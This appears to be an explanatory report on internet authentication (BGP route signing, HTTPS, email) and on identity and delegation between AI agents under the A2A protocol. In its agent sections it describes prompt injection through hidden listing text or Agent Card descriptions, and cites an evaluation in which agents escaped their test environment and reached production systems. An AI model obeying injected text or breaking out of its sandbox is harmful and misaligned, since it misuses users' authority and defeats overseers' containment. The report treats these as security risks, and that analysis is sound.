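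Partial adoption also lets attackers switch methods. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes two networks that falsely announced 13 small blocks belonging to China's three big carriers, starting in June. From 19 July they left the true origin in place and forged the path leading to it, which ROV does not check. At one point this affected 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. They switched while Chinese carriers were signing their routes in bulk. The timing fits Servillo and colleagues' prediction that attackers will move to whatever remains unprotected, but one campaign can't show that signing caused the change.

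### What sped adoption up, and who started checking

HTTPS recovered from a weak start. In 2006 a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000 and took some work to install. Visa and MasterCard required online shops to use HTTPS. Ozment and Schechter class this as a partial mandate, meant to bring in enough adopters for the rest to follow. The rest did not, and fewer than 300,000 certificates were in use when .com alone had 40 million names.

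Two changes then lowered the cost of HTTPS and gave sites more reason to adopt it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that software could request and renew automatically. In July 2018, Google's Chrome browser began labeling every unencrypted page "Not secure", so sites without HTTPS now looked unsafe to visitors. By Google's count, HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page visits in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate because they overlapped and most of the rise came before Chrome labeled all unencrypted pages.

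HTTPS had an advantage that routing and phone networks lacked. Browsers already checked certificates automatically, and a few companies made nearly all the browsers. Those companies could use a software update to change how browsers handled unencrypted sites for billions of people, without persuading each user to start checking. They still moved slowly, and at first only warned users about unencrypted sites instead of blocking them. In October 2025, Google announced that, starting a year later, Chrome would by default ask users for permission before their first visit to a public site without HTTPS.

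Email has a similar concentration of receivers. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Google's strictest rules apply to anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and require SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record. Early adopters of authentication usually gain nothing, but a company that ignored these rules risked losing access to a large share of its customers' inboxes. The rules got senders to sign their mail because the big receivers were already checking. They did less for mail sent elsewhere, since Google accepts a DMARC record with a policy of taking no action when a message fails.

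In routing, the largest carriers had the same role as the browser makers. By 2022 all but a couple of them rejected invalid routes, so an organization that signed a ROA got some protection immediately. In April 2024 the American carrier Zayo began rejecting invalid routes from its customers as well as from other large carriers, leaving one holdout in this group. Some cloud companies also require ROAs from customers who bring their own addresses, according to Gouda and colleagues. No government required the carriers to check routes, which is evidence against the idea that only a mandate can overcome the incentives. But these carriers were few, technically skilled and exposed to each other's mistakes.

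The legal deadline for caller ID authentication quickly led phone companies to sign a large number of calls where their equipment could carry signatures. It did less to change how they handle unsigned calls, which they may still deliver. The decision to reject a call remains mostly with the companies, which fear blocking a real one.

The clearest case of signing on its own is China. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the country's coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. China's national registry, CNNIC, published the records for the major carriers, so one organization did in weeks what would have taken thousands of separate decisions elsewhere. CNNIC's published authorizations rose from 2,336 to 95,535, and those for China Mobile's main network rose from 100 to 20,761. By IPinfo's count, China accounted for almost 60% of the past year's worldwide growth in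 signed IPv4 addresses.

Indonesia had a smaller surge in 2025, from 66% to 91% in three months, according to APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025). Across Southeast Asia, APNIC found 92.4% of IPv4 routes valid in early 2026, but the wider Asia-Pacific region checks routes less than any other region.

Kentik's figures for China also measure signing and do not show whether Chinese networks reject invalid routes. The new records helped abroad immediately because the big international carriers were already checking routes. The records do much less to stop a false route that one Chinese network passes to another, unless one of the two checks it.

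## How do AI agents from different organizations establish who they are?

A2A has no identity system of its own because its designers, unlike those of SS7, BGP and caller ID, could rely on HTTPS and OAuth. Under A2A, an agent is an ordinary business application on the web, and companies connecting their agents use the same kinds of certificates, keys and tokens as for any other online service.

### One order, step by step

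Suppose the car repair shop's agent wants to buy a brake part from a supplier whose website is supplier.example. Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the first stable release (March 2026), describes how such an exchange works.

The shop's agent starts by fetching the supplier's Agent Card, a public file that every A2A agent must have. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, the web address that takes requests and, usually, the ways to log in. The shop's agent can look for it at a standard location on the supplier's domain. It connects over HTTPS, and the supplier's server uses a certificate to prove that it controls supplier.example. The certificate only ties the server to a domain name, so the shop has to know from somewhere else, such as an old invoice, that the domain belongs to the right supplier. The shop hasn't proved anything to the supplier yet and doesn't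 need to, because the card is public.

The shop could instead get the card from an online catalog of agents. HTTPS then proves only that the shop has reached the catalog's server, so the shop has to trust the catalog to have the right card.

The agent now reads the supplier's login requirements, though neither side proves anything to the other at this step. The supplier may ask for an API key, a password or token, a login through OAuth or OpenID Connect (an identity system built on OAuth), or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.

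Then the shop needs a credential, and A2A does not cover how to get one. The shop obtains it through a separate process, and the supplier must not publish it in the card (Red Hat, 2025). For example, someone at the shop might open a trade account, and the supplier might look up the shop's business registration before issuing a key. The supplier learns who the shop is during this process. A careless supplier may learn very little, much as Lingo knew little about whether its customer had a right to the numbers it displayed. Two agents that have just found each other can't skip this step unless the supplier lets anyone sign up automatically.

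Once it has a credential, the shop's agent sends the order over HTTPS to the address in the card, attaching the credential to this request and every later one. The address can be on a different domain from the card, in which case the server proves control of the address's domain. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from a company that sells software for managing such traffic, the A2A message has no place for the identity of the user or the client. The supplier has to identify the shop from the credential.

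When the order arrives, the supplier's server must check the credential to authenticate the shop. An API key shows that the sender has a copy of the key issued to the shop. Mutual TLS is stronger, because the sender proves that it holds a private key without revealing it. Neither method identifies which of the shop's agents placed the order or shows whether a mechanic asked for the part. If the check succeeds, the server applies the supplier's authorization rules, such as a spending limit for the account.

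If the part takes a week to arrive, the supplier's agent can report progress by contacting a web address that the shop gave it. This time the supplier has to authenticate itself to the shop, using a credential that the shop supplied for these callbacks.

### What the specification requires

The specification uses "must", "should" and "may" as the IETF defines them. A developer has to follow a "must", can depart from a "should" for a good reason, and can ignore a "may". The table covers the rules that matter most for identity.

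| Subject | Required | Recommended | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Encryption, in real use | TLS 1.3 or later | |
| Server's identity | | Client checks the server's certificate | |
| Agent Card | Server provides one | | Naming the organization behind the agent; listing login methods |
| Card signature | Set steps for any client that checks one; no expired or revoked keys | Client checks at least one signature before trusting a card | Signing the card; keeping a store of trusted keys |
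| Client's identity | Server authenticates every request, using the login requirements it has declared | Server logs failures and limits repeated attempts | |
| Authorization | Server checks every request | Server's owner documents its policy | Basis for the decision, such as user, role or organization |
| Credentials | Both sides keep them secret | Regular replacement; a way to revoke them | |
| Callbacks | Agent sends the client's chosen credential, and client checks it | HTTPS address; a separate token for each callback arrangement | |

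The weakest written rule is probably the one about the server's identity. The specification requires the client to encrypt its connection but only recommends that it check the server's certificate, and encryption doesn't protect data sent to an impostor. This should matter less in practice, because standard web software checks certificates unless a developer turns the check off.

The rule on the client's identity also has a gap. The server must authenticate requests according to its declared requirements, but the card's fields for declaring them are optional. An agent that declares none could apparently take requests from anyone and still comply. That is sensible for an agent that gives out weather forecasts, but not for one that accepts orders on credit.

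A2A is stricter than Diameter, whose protections operators could choose not to use. But a company can meet all of A2A's requirements with an API key and an unsigned Agent Card that doesn't name the company.

### What a signed card proves

Anyone who can alter an Agent Card can redirect the work. According to the documentation for AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, the card is the client's only source for the agent's address and login requirements. A false card could send the shop's orders to another server or remove the need to log in. HTTPS protects the card while it travels from the supplier's server to the shop, but not after the shop has stored it or when it arrives through a catalog. A signature stays with the card in those cases too.

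Two programs can write the same information with different spacing or in a different order, so the supplier puts its card into a standard form before signing it. It removes any existing signatures and certain fields that contain only default values, then sorts the remaining fields and strips out unnecessary spaces. It computes a signature from the result with its private key and adds the signature to the card, along with the name of the key and, optionally, a link to the matching public key. The shop's agent prepares the card it received in the same way and checks the signature. Even a genuine card can fail this check if the two programs drop different fields.

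Knowing whose key signed the card is the hard part. A forger can sign a false card with their own key and link to that key, and the signature will be valid. The shop therefore needs a reason from outside the card to trust the key. It might have received the key when it opened its account, or it might accept only keys published on the supplier's own domain. The second method again relies on the web's certificate authorities as trust anchors. The signature then protects copies of the card, but gives the shop no information about the supplier beyond what HTTPS already provides.

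For signed caller ID, the key needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities. A2A has no list of approved authorities. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, each company has to decide which signers to accept, where to get their keys, and what to do when someone revokes a key or card. The cards also have no expiry date, so an old card pointing to an address the supplier has given up will pass the check as long as the shop trusts the key.

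A valid signature from a trusted key proves that the holder of the key approved exactly this card. It doesn't prove that the card is accurate, since the supplier wrote the description of its own agent, and it doesn't make the text safe for a language model to read. In *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, Ghumare (2026) advises treating every card as untrusted input because its descriptions can contain instructions aimed at the model. Ghumare also writes that signing "does not fix identity", and that the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organization behind the key.

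The signature also doesn't prove that the software answering at the address is the agent described in the card. It covers only the card file, so it would still verify if the supplier replaced the language model or an intruder took over the server. Some computers can help with this through remote attestation, in which a chip records what software the machine loaded and signs the record. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that neither A2A nor MCP includes attestation. Adding it would only partly solve the problem, because many agents call a language model that runs on another company's computers, and a record of the agent's own machine would not cover that model.

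A signed card can help a supplier prove its identity, but only to a client that already has the right key, and the specification doesn't require the supplier to sign the card or the client to check the signature. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) nonetheless describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification" that ensures trust between agents, and the Linux Foundation used nearly the same words that month.

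Signing is also new. According to Ghumare, the field for signatures first appeared in version 0.3, in July 2025, and version 1.0 settled exactly how to produce and check them. The developer sokoliva (2025) added tools for both to A2A's official Python software in December 2025. The JavaScript version reached 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification did.

As long as only some suppliers sign, clients face the same problem as Bob did with his unsigned email. A client that strictly follows the specification's advice to check a signature first has to refuse unsigned agents, even those that comply with the rules.

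### Why A2A left identity to the web

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* explains that companies have already invested in login systems, monitoring and staff who understand them, so A2A was meant to work with these "instead of inventing new, proprietary standards". The documentation adds that agents keep their memory and tools hidden from each other, which suits the web's usual client-server arrangement.

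The slow spread of BGPsec and DNSSEC supports this choice. An A2A agent can use the web's existing certificates immediately, without certificate authorities having to change anything.

In A2A, HTTPS cryptographically verifies the server's domain, mutual TLS does the same for the client, and agent cards can have signatures. But a domain can host hundreds of agents, and a developer can follow every A2A requirement without giving any of them its own cryptographic identity. The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), which is not a standard, overstates this gap by describing A2A as having "no cryptographic verification of agent identity".

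The same draft objects that a card reveals all of an agent's abilities to anyone who fetches it, and proposes a format that lets the agent disclose them selectively. A2A already partly addresses this by letting the server show a longer version of the card only to clients that have logged in.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that A2A relies on existing security mechanisms and each company's policies, so the two sides need further arrangements before an agent's authority has legal effect. In the repair shop's case, the trade account's terms would have to state whether the agent's orders bind the shop, and up to what amount. No authentication protocol could settle that by itself, so this seems less a flaw in A2A than work that companies still have to do.

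A2A's approach works well for companies that already do business with each other, because they have somewhere to exchange credentials and a contract to fall back on, but much less well for strangers. Yet one of the specification's stated goals is for agents to find each other dynamically. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so each company has to build or buy its own index of agents. If a company instead lets its agent search the web for suppliers, it will get each supplier's verified domain name and the supplier's own description of itself.

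### Three other ways to identify an agent

Engineers are working on other identity schemes that could replace parts of this arrangement or add to it. The schemes differ most in their trust anchors.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project, uses decentralized identifiers. Each identifier points to a document containing the owner's public keys, and the owner proves control of the identifier by signing with the matching private key. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, approved the general format in 2022. With ANP, the repair shop would publish its own document and sign its request, and the supplier would fetch the document and check the signature. The shop wouldn't need an account first. But ANP's own type of identifier is based on a web domain, and the supplier fetches the document over HTTPS, so ANP still relies on the web's certificate authorities for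 trust. The supplier also still has to find out whether the domain belongs to a real repair shop.

WIMSE, short for Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, is an IETF working group that started in 2024. A workload is a running program. In the group's approach, the computing platform that starts a program also gives it a short-lived credential containing the program's name, so the program doesn't need a stored password that could leak. The trust anchor is an authority run by the organization, which suits a company whose programs mostly communicate with each other. To use this approach with the supplier, the shop would need the supplier to accept the shop's authority and rely on it to identify the shop's programs correctly. Of the schemes discussed here, this one comes closest to identifying the running software, since the platform that issues the credential also started the program.

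Web Bot Auth began as a way for websites to check which automated visitors are genuine, since any program can claim to be Google's crawler. The company that operates the visitor signs each web request and publishes its public keys on its own domain, where the website can fetch them. The underlying signature format has been an IETF standard since 2024. Certificate authorities vouch for the domain, but websites often let a security company such as Cloudflare decide whom to admit. Cloudflare keeps a list of approved operators, which makes it a trust anchor too for any site that uses the list. The signature identifies the company that operates the agent but not the customer the agent is working for.

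| Scheme | What it identifies | Trust anchor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A over HTTPS | Server by domain; client by a credential it obtained earlier | Web certificate authorities for the server; whoever issued the credential for the client | Stable version since March 2026 |
| ANP | An agent, under a web domain | Web certificate authorities | Community specification, not a formal standard |
| WIMSE | A running program | The organization's own authority | Main documents still IETF drafts in early 2026 |
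| Web Bot Auth | The company operating an automated client | Web certificate authorities, often with a security company's list | Main documents still IETF drafts in early 2026; Cloudflare and OpenAI began using it in 2025 |

Companies can combine these schemes. A supplier could, for example, use A2A to describe its agent and Web Bot Auth to recognize callers that have no account, since A2A's signed Agent Card only helps the client identify the supplier.

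ANP seems to be the furthest from wide adoption. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026), an October survey, cites a suggested order for adopting agent protocols that puts ANP last, as an extension for decentralized marketplaces. That order is partly out of date, because it lists IBM's Agent Communication Protocol as a separate step before A2A, and IBM's protocol merged into A2A in August 2025.

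### Who governs A2A, and who uses it

Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, which announced the project on 23 June 2025 as a protocol for "secure agent-to-agent communication" (Linux Foundation, 2025). In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is itself part of the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the move puts A2A in the same foundation as MCP.

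These bodies govern the protocol's text but don't decide who may run an agent, so anyone with a web domain can publish a card and start taking requests. They also can't expel an agent that misbehaves, whereas the STI-GA can revoke a phone company's right to sign calls.

Supporters of A2A usually cite the number of organizations behind it. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) says that support grew from more than 50 organizations in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have also built A2A into the platforms where their customers run agents. However, an organization can support a standard without running anything on it, and a platform feature shows only that customers could use A2A. The announcement mentions production use in supply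 chains, finance, insurance and IT, but it names no customers in those fields and doesn't separate use inside a company from use between companies.

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. The sample is small, and the figure does not contradict the 150 supporters, since it counts use rather than support. It does suggest that backing A2A is much more common than using it.

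*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an undated page from the software catalog APIs.io, lists 421 providers that publish a public Agent Card. It concludes that most published cards "are not actually A2A", yet it classes 258 of the 421, about 61%, as properly structured. Its test is also doubtful, because one of its reasons for failing a card is a field called supportedInterfaces, which version 1.0 of the specification requires. Some of the rejected cards may therefore follow a newer version of the specification than the test does.

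A well-formed card may not lead to a working agent. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, looked at companies that publish cards and found that most had a generic one with a single skill, created automatically by the service that hosts their technical documentation. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, was an exception. So a count of cards partly measures how many companies use such a service.

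*A2A agent card*, published by the website-checking company Lumar, described A2A in July 2026 as standard inside business platforms but "still rare on the open web". Lumar knew of no public card whose publisher it could verifiably identify. This is hard to reconcile with a list of 421 providers unless Lumar used a much stricter standard for identification, but both sources suggest that business between agents with no prior relationship has barely begun.

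In Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes how the cloud data company Eon built an assistant out of several specialized agents. When three of them had to run as separate programs, Eon connected them through A2A rather than designing an interface for each. The team would choose A2A again, but found that it did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, so an agent further along had no standard way to learn whose request it was handling. Eon could fix this itself because it controls all of its agents, but two companies would have to agree on a fix.

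The clearest example of A2A linking agents from different companies comes from phones. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the standard way for its phone assistant, Celia, to communicate with agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect, so a user can ask Celia to send a message or start a call. The foundation says this involves "dual authorization" but doesn't define the term. Neither company has to work out whether an unknown party is genuine, because both are large and well known, they can negotiate directly, and Huawei controls the operating system on which the two agents connect.

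No published count of signed cards has turned up. Making one would be easy, because the cards are public and any signature is in the file. The maintainers of a catalog that already collects hundreds of cards could count the signatures in an afternoon. Finding out how many clients check those signatures would be much harder, because a client that ignores a bad signature may leave no trace visible to outsiders.

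## What happens to authority when one agent passes a task to another?

A signed Agent Card helps a client identify the agent it contacts, but that agent may hand the work to others that the client never sees. Suppose Maria asks her travel agent, an AI agent run by a travel company, to book a room in Lisbon on 3 March for at most $200. Her travel agent passes the request to a room broker's agent, which passes it to the hotel's agent. Maria pays through a payment service that the hotel accepts.

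The hotel has never dealt with Maria or her travel company. Before it reserves a room and takes payment, it wants evidence that Maria asked for a room, that she agreed to pay up to $200, and that the broker is entitled to act on her request. How much the hotel can verify depends on what the broker sends.

### Three ways to pass on the request

When Maria signed up with the travel company, her payment service issued the company an access token, a piece of data that lets a program use part of her account. The travel agent could forward this token to the broker, which would forward it to the hotel. The hotel could check the token with the payment service and learn that Maria had authorized somebody to spend her money. But most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, so the hotel couldn't tell whether the broker got the token from the travel agent or stole it. The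 hotel would also have a copy, which it could use for anything Maria lets her travel agent do, such as buying a flight. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) notes that the MCP specification treats this kind of forwarding as a mistake to avoid.

With the delegation form of OAuth token exchange, the broker instead presents the token to the payment service, proves its own identity, and asks for a new token to use at the hotel. The new token has one field for the person, Maria, and another for the current actor, the broker. It can also list the travel agent as an earlier actor. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) points out that the standard for this has existed since January 2020, but most agent systems still act under the user's name alone.

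The payment service writes the whole exchanged token, so the hotel has to trust it for everything the token contains. If the service mistakenly raised the limit to $500, the hotel couldn't tell. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an IETF draft and not a standard, raises this objection. It would allow each step only to narrow authority, and notes that with existing tokens this often depends on the issuer's policy, which an outside company can't check. The token exchange standard also requires the hotel to base its decision only on Maria and the current actor, and to treat any earlier actors as background information.

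In a third arrangement, every party signs what it passes on. The payment service signs a permission for the travel agent to book one room in Lisbon on 3 March for at most $200, and includes the travel agent's public key. The travel agent adds a permission for the broker, perhaps limited to hotels in the city center, and signs it with the matching private key. The broker sends both permissions to the hotel, along with a request signed with its own key.

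The hotel checks the payment service's signature against a key it already trusts. It then checks each later signature against the key named in the previous permission. The hotel should accept a price no higher than the lowest spending limit in the chain. If the travel agent had written $500 in its permission to the broker, the limit would still be $200.

| Can the hotel verify... | Forwarded token | Exchanged token | Signed permissions |
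|---|---|---|---|
| That Maria authorized spending? | Yes, by asking the payment service | Yes, on the payment service's word | Yes, on the payment service's word |
| That the broker is the one asking? | No | Yes | Yes |
| That the travel agent gave the broker the task? | No | Only on the payment service's word | Yes, from the travel agent's signature |
| That nobody raised the $200 limit? | Only if the original token includes it | No | Yes |

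The signed permissions resemble BGPsec, in which each network signs the route it passes on, and they have a similar weakness. If the travel company identifies itself to the broker with an ordinary API key and signs nothing, the chain of signatures breaks there. Sweeney (2026) asked on an IETF mailing list for guidance on this case, in which some steps use API keys, cookies or a company's own login system.

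### The confused deputy

The broker could also send none of Maria's authority and instead book her room under its own business account, which lets it book any room at any price. The hotel then sees only the broker, much as phone networks saw only the name of the operator that had leased out its Global Titles.

This makes the broker's agent a possible "confused deputy", a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy has legitimate authority, which someone else gets it to use on their behalf. Hardy's example was a compiler (a program that translates code) at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept statistics there. A customer told it to save output under the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler overwrote the billing data because it had permission to change the file,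 even though the customer didn't.

The broker's agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. Hidden text in a hotel listing might get it to book the penthouse for a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. The request would pass all the hotel's checks, because the broker did send it and is allowed to book penthouses. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, add that checking each of an agent's tools separately doesn't prevent this, because the harm can come from a combination of permitted actions.

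Hardy's remedy was to make the requester supply the authority with the request. If the broker's agent had to present a customer's permission for each booking, the hidden text could not get the stranger a penthouse, because the stranger has no permission to pass on. The text could still get the agent to misuse Maria's permission, but only for one room in Lisbon at up to $200.

Forwarding a token can also cause confusion about who is allowed to use it. Maria's payment service issued the token for the travel company to use, so a hotel that accepts it from the broker is acting on authority Maria never meant the broker to have.

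### What each restriction prevents

Attenuation is the rule that authority can shrink but never grow as agents pass it along. It prevents the broker from turning a $200 permission into a $500 one, but it doesn't prevent the hotel from using the $200 permission somewhere else.

To prevent that, the payment service can name an intended recipient in the token. As long as an airline checks this field, it will reject a token meant only for the hotel. This protects Maria against a dishonest or hacked hotel, a concern when her request passes through companies she has never heard of.

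Even if a token names the hotel as its intended recipient, a thief who copies it from the broker can use it there unless the token is also bound to its holder. To bind it, the payment service puts the broker's public key in the token, and the broker has to sign each request with the matching private key. The thief can't produce that signature without the private key.

If the thief gets the private key too, expiry limits how long the key is useful. Maria's booking should take minutes, so her permission could lapse the same evening. Expiry also ends forgotten permissions, which would otherwise still work a year later.

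Revocation cancels a permission before it expires, for example because Maria changes her mind or somebody discovers the theft. In a chain, revoking one permission has to cancel everything that depends on it. If Maria dismisses her travel agent, the broker's permission should stop working too, even though Maria may not know the broker exists. The hotel will only learn of this if it asks the payment service or checks a list of revoked permissions. One advantage of signed permissions is that the hotel can verify them without contacting anyone, but if it does so, it won't find out about a revocation. The usual compromise is to make permissions expire very quickly, although long tasks then have to be interrupted to renew them.

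Standards already exist for most of what agents need to pass authority safely. Lotfi and Karim list one for token exchange, one for naming a token's intended recipient, and one, called DPoP, for binding a token to a key. They criticize agent protocols for making these standards optional, because one company then can't assume another uses them. Phone operators had the same problem with Diameter, whose protections were also optional.

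### What A2A passes on

Lotfi and Karim report that A2A establishes identity only for the connection between two agents. The hotel's agent can identify the broker that called it, but the protocol doesn't provide Maria's name or the travel agent's, so the hotel's agent has to decide whether to accept the booking without that information. Lotfi and Karim reviewed the protocol and earlier research but did not measure how companies run A2A. However, engineers at Eon had the same problem with their own agents, so it matters in practice.

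A2A lets an agent ask for more authority partway through a task. Suppose the hotel's cheapest free room costs $230. The hotel's agent can pause and report that it needs authorization. The broker's agent then pauses its task and passes the question back, and so on until Maria sees it and approves the higher price. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from an open-source project that builds identity and messaging tools for agents, explains that A2A standardizes this pause but doesn't define what Maria's answer means. The protocol doesn't specify whether her approval covers one room or several, how long it lasts, or how she can withdraw it. A2A's current draft does forbid agents to assume that the approval covers later messages about the same task.

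A2A requests also have no field for the action the sender wants. The broker sends ordinary text, such as "please book a double room for Maria", and the hotel's agent works out what to do. The hotel therefore has no definite action to check against a rule such as "brokers may book but not cancel" until its agent calls the booking system.

### Proposed remedies

Engineers disagree about whether agents need new delegation protocols. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying OAuth and WIMSE instead of inventing new protocols. It is a draft by employees of companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. But the IETF group that maintains OAuth is reconsidering some of its assumptions. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings in September about whether those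 assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. The group has not necessarily adopted the proposals discussed there.

AGNTCY would add a permission tied to a single task. In the booking example, Maria's approval would produce a token naming her, each agent in the chain, the task number, the action (book) and the hotel. The token would contain a key that the sender has to prove it holds, and it would expire when the task ended. To make A2A requests checkable, the broker would also declare the action it wants in a separate field. The hotel would use this declaration only to limit what the broker could do, so the broker would not gain extra authority by declaring more than Maria allowed.

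Much of this is still only planned. AGNTCY's software can already verify who published an agent, allow or block particular tools for each agent, and hold a call until a person approves it. It checks the rules again at every call. It doesn't yet issue the single-task token, and nobody has built the field for declared actions or the link between AGNTCY's approvals and A2A's pause. AGNTCY gives no test results.

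It cites an OpenAI evaluation as a warning. Agents trying to solve a security benchmark escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Single-task permissions would probably not have prevented the escape, since the agents used a flaw rather than a permission, but such permissions might have reduced what the agents could do with any credentials they found afterwards.

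*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity card that limits what an agent can do, with separate signatures for the agent's developer, its code, the company operating it and the setting it runs in. The developer signs a maximum set of abilities, the operator can only reduce it, and an agent that delegates a task can't pass on more abilities than it has. Zou and colleagues argue that many rival systems rely on rules checked while the agent runs, so an administrator's mistake in those rules can widen an agent's powers. Under InterSAGE, the hotel would reject anything outside the signed limits, whatever the broker's settings were.

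That argument is reasonable, but Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave the security proofs, speed tests and experience with real use to later publications. They compare InterSAGE with more than 50 related efforts, using categories they chose themselves, and conclude that no other design covers as much.

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) has had the most testing of the three. It uses Nostr, a network of independent servers called relays that store and forward signed messages. Each permission is a signed message that lists what the recipient may do, when the permission ends, how many more times agents may pass it on, and which earlier permission it comes from. A verifier follows these links back from the last permission and rejects the chain if any permission is broader than the one it comes from. The sender can replace an old permission with a new one, so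 a single message can cancel a permission and everything that depends on it.

Larsen and Moghaddam built a working prototype, had a panel of experts assess the design, and ran eleven benchmarks. Checking a permission took less than a millisecond without a network connection, and the time rose in proportion to the length of the chain. They also listed 19 ways the system could fail. The system passed their tests for 17 of these, they bounded another by analysis, and they acknowledge the last as a limitation of the design. The results show that checking a chain of permissions is fast, but not whether companies would adopt the system, because the tests used a prototype and a simulated payment network.

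NostrAgent also avoids any central authority, which has drawbacks. Relays don't share messages with each other, so a hotel could miss a cancellation that the sender published only on other relays. And a valid chain starting from an unknown key proves that whoever holds the key gave permission, but not that this person is Maria or can pay. In NostrAgent, ratings from other agents and a payment attached to each request are meant to provide that missing assurance. In the booking example, the payment service provides it by vouching that Maria can pay.

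### Tracing a task back to a person

Permissions are checked before the booking, but Maria may also need to find out afterwards what went wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request went through three agents, belonging to the user, a booking agency and an airline. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

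In this design, each party records its own part in what the user asked for and approved, what each agent did, who passed which authority to whom, and how permissions changed along the way. A shared tracking number links the records. The parties can also register them in a log that nobody can alter later, so that a company can't rewrite its account after a dispute begins. Because the agents may be unreliable, the design relies on comparing their records with those of the services they used. It can't help if a service refuses to keep records, or if all the companies involved conspire.

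Kühlewind is trying to start an IETF working group on this subject, called AUDIT. In May, Kühlewind asked for a session to launch the group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026), and the IETF declined on 6 July. A session did take place in San Francisco in November. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which tests whether enough people agree on a problem to form a group. In its agenda, the IETF scheduled 90 minutes, a third of it for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and banned presentations of draft solutions, so the session settled no technical design. Whether it produced enough support for a working group is unclear, because no minutes have turned up.

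The strongest objection to such records is about privacy. A trail that connects every step to Maria also reveals what she is planning. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan, who attended the San Francisco meetings, imagines someone asking an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking might show that this person looked at several airlines, but the agent's instructions would reveal the medical condition, the budget and the interview.

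Kühlewind and Birkholz take this seriously. They warn that the tracking information alone can show outsiders who took part in a task, roughly how large it was and how the work was divided. They suggest several protections:

- The shared log could hold only a hash, a short code computed from a record, while the record itself stays private. The log would still reveal that something happened at a certain time.
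- Maria's agents could use a different identifier with each company, so that the hotel and an airline couldn't match their records.
- The travel company could replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code before contacting the broker, and keep the key to that code.
- Agents could encrypt the tracking number so that only a chosen auditor can read it.

Each of these makes investigation harder for somebody. If only the travel company can decode the earlier steps, an auditor needs its cooperation, even though the company may be at fault. Encrypting to an independent auditor avoids that problem, but Maria and all the companies have to agree on the auditor in advance.

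Flanagan also points out that a service can often check authority without learning who granted it. The payment service could sign Maria's permission over to a new key made for this trip and leave out her name. The broker would learn that some customer is allowed to spend $200 on a room in Lisbon, which is all it needs. The hotel will want a guest's name when Maria arrives, but it doesn't need to know about her flight or her interview. The payment service could still identify her if a court ordered it to. This seems a better default than sending her name to every company in the chain, though the payment service would still know a great deal about her.

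### What a permission leaves out

Suppose the hotel's agent books Maria a $195 room that is non-refundable and an hour by bus from her meeting. The booking passes every check because each signature is genuine, each permission is narrower than the last, and the price is under the limit. But Maria would never have chosen this room. She could have required free cancellation and a central location, but only if she had thought of it beforehand. AGNTCY concedes that the user's goal is free-form text, which later systems can't use to check an action. Its single-task token would therefore limit the action and the hotel, but not the purpose.

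A series of permitted actions can also produce a result nobody wanted. The broker's agent might reserve three rooms at $180 each to keep Maria's options open. Each reservation is within her limit, and only a single-use permission would stop the second. Lotfi and Karim give a more serious example, in which a hospital agent speeds up several patients' discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they break a rule about how long patients must stay under observation. No attacker is involved, and checking each action separately would not reveal the problem.

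Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise say their records don't solve the problem of alignment, meaning whether the model behind an agent pursues what its user actually wants. The records might show that Maria asked for a room near her meeting and that the broker's agent dropped this condition, but she would find out after the hotel had charged her.

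## How far has impersonation between AI agents been shown?

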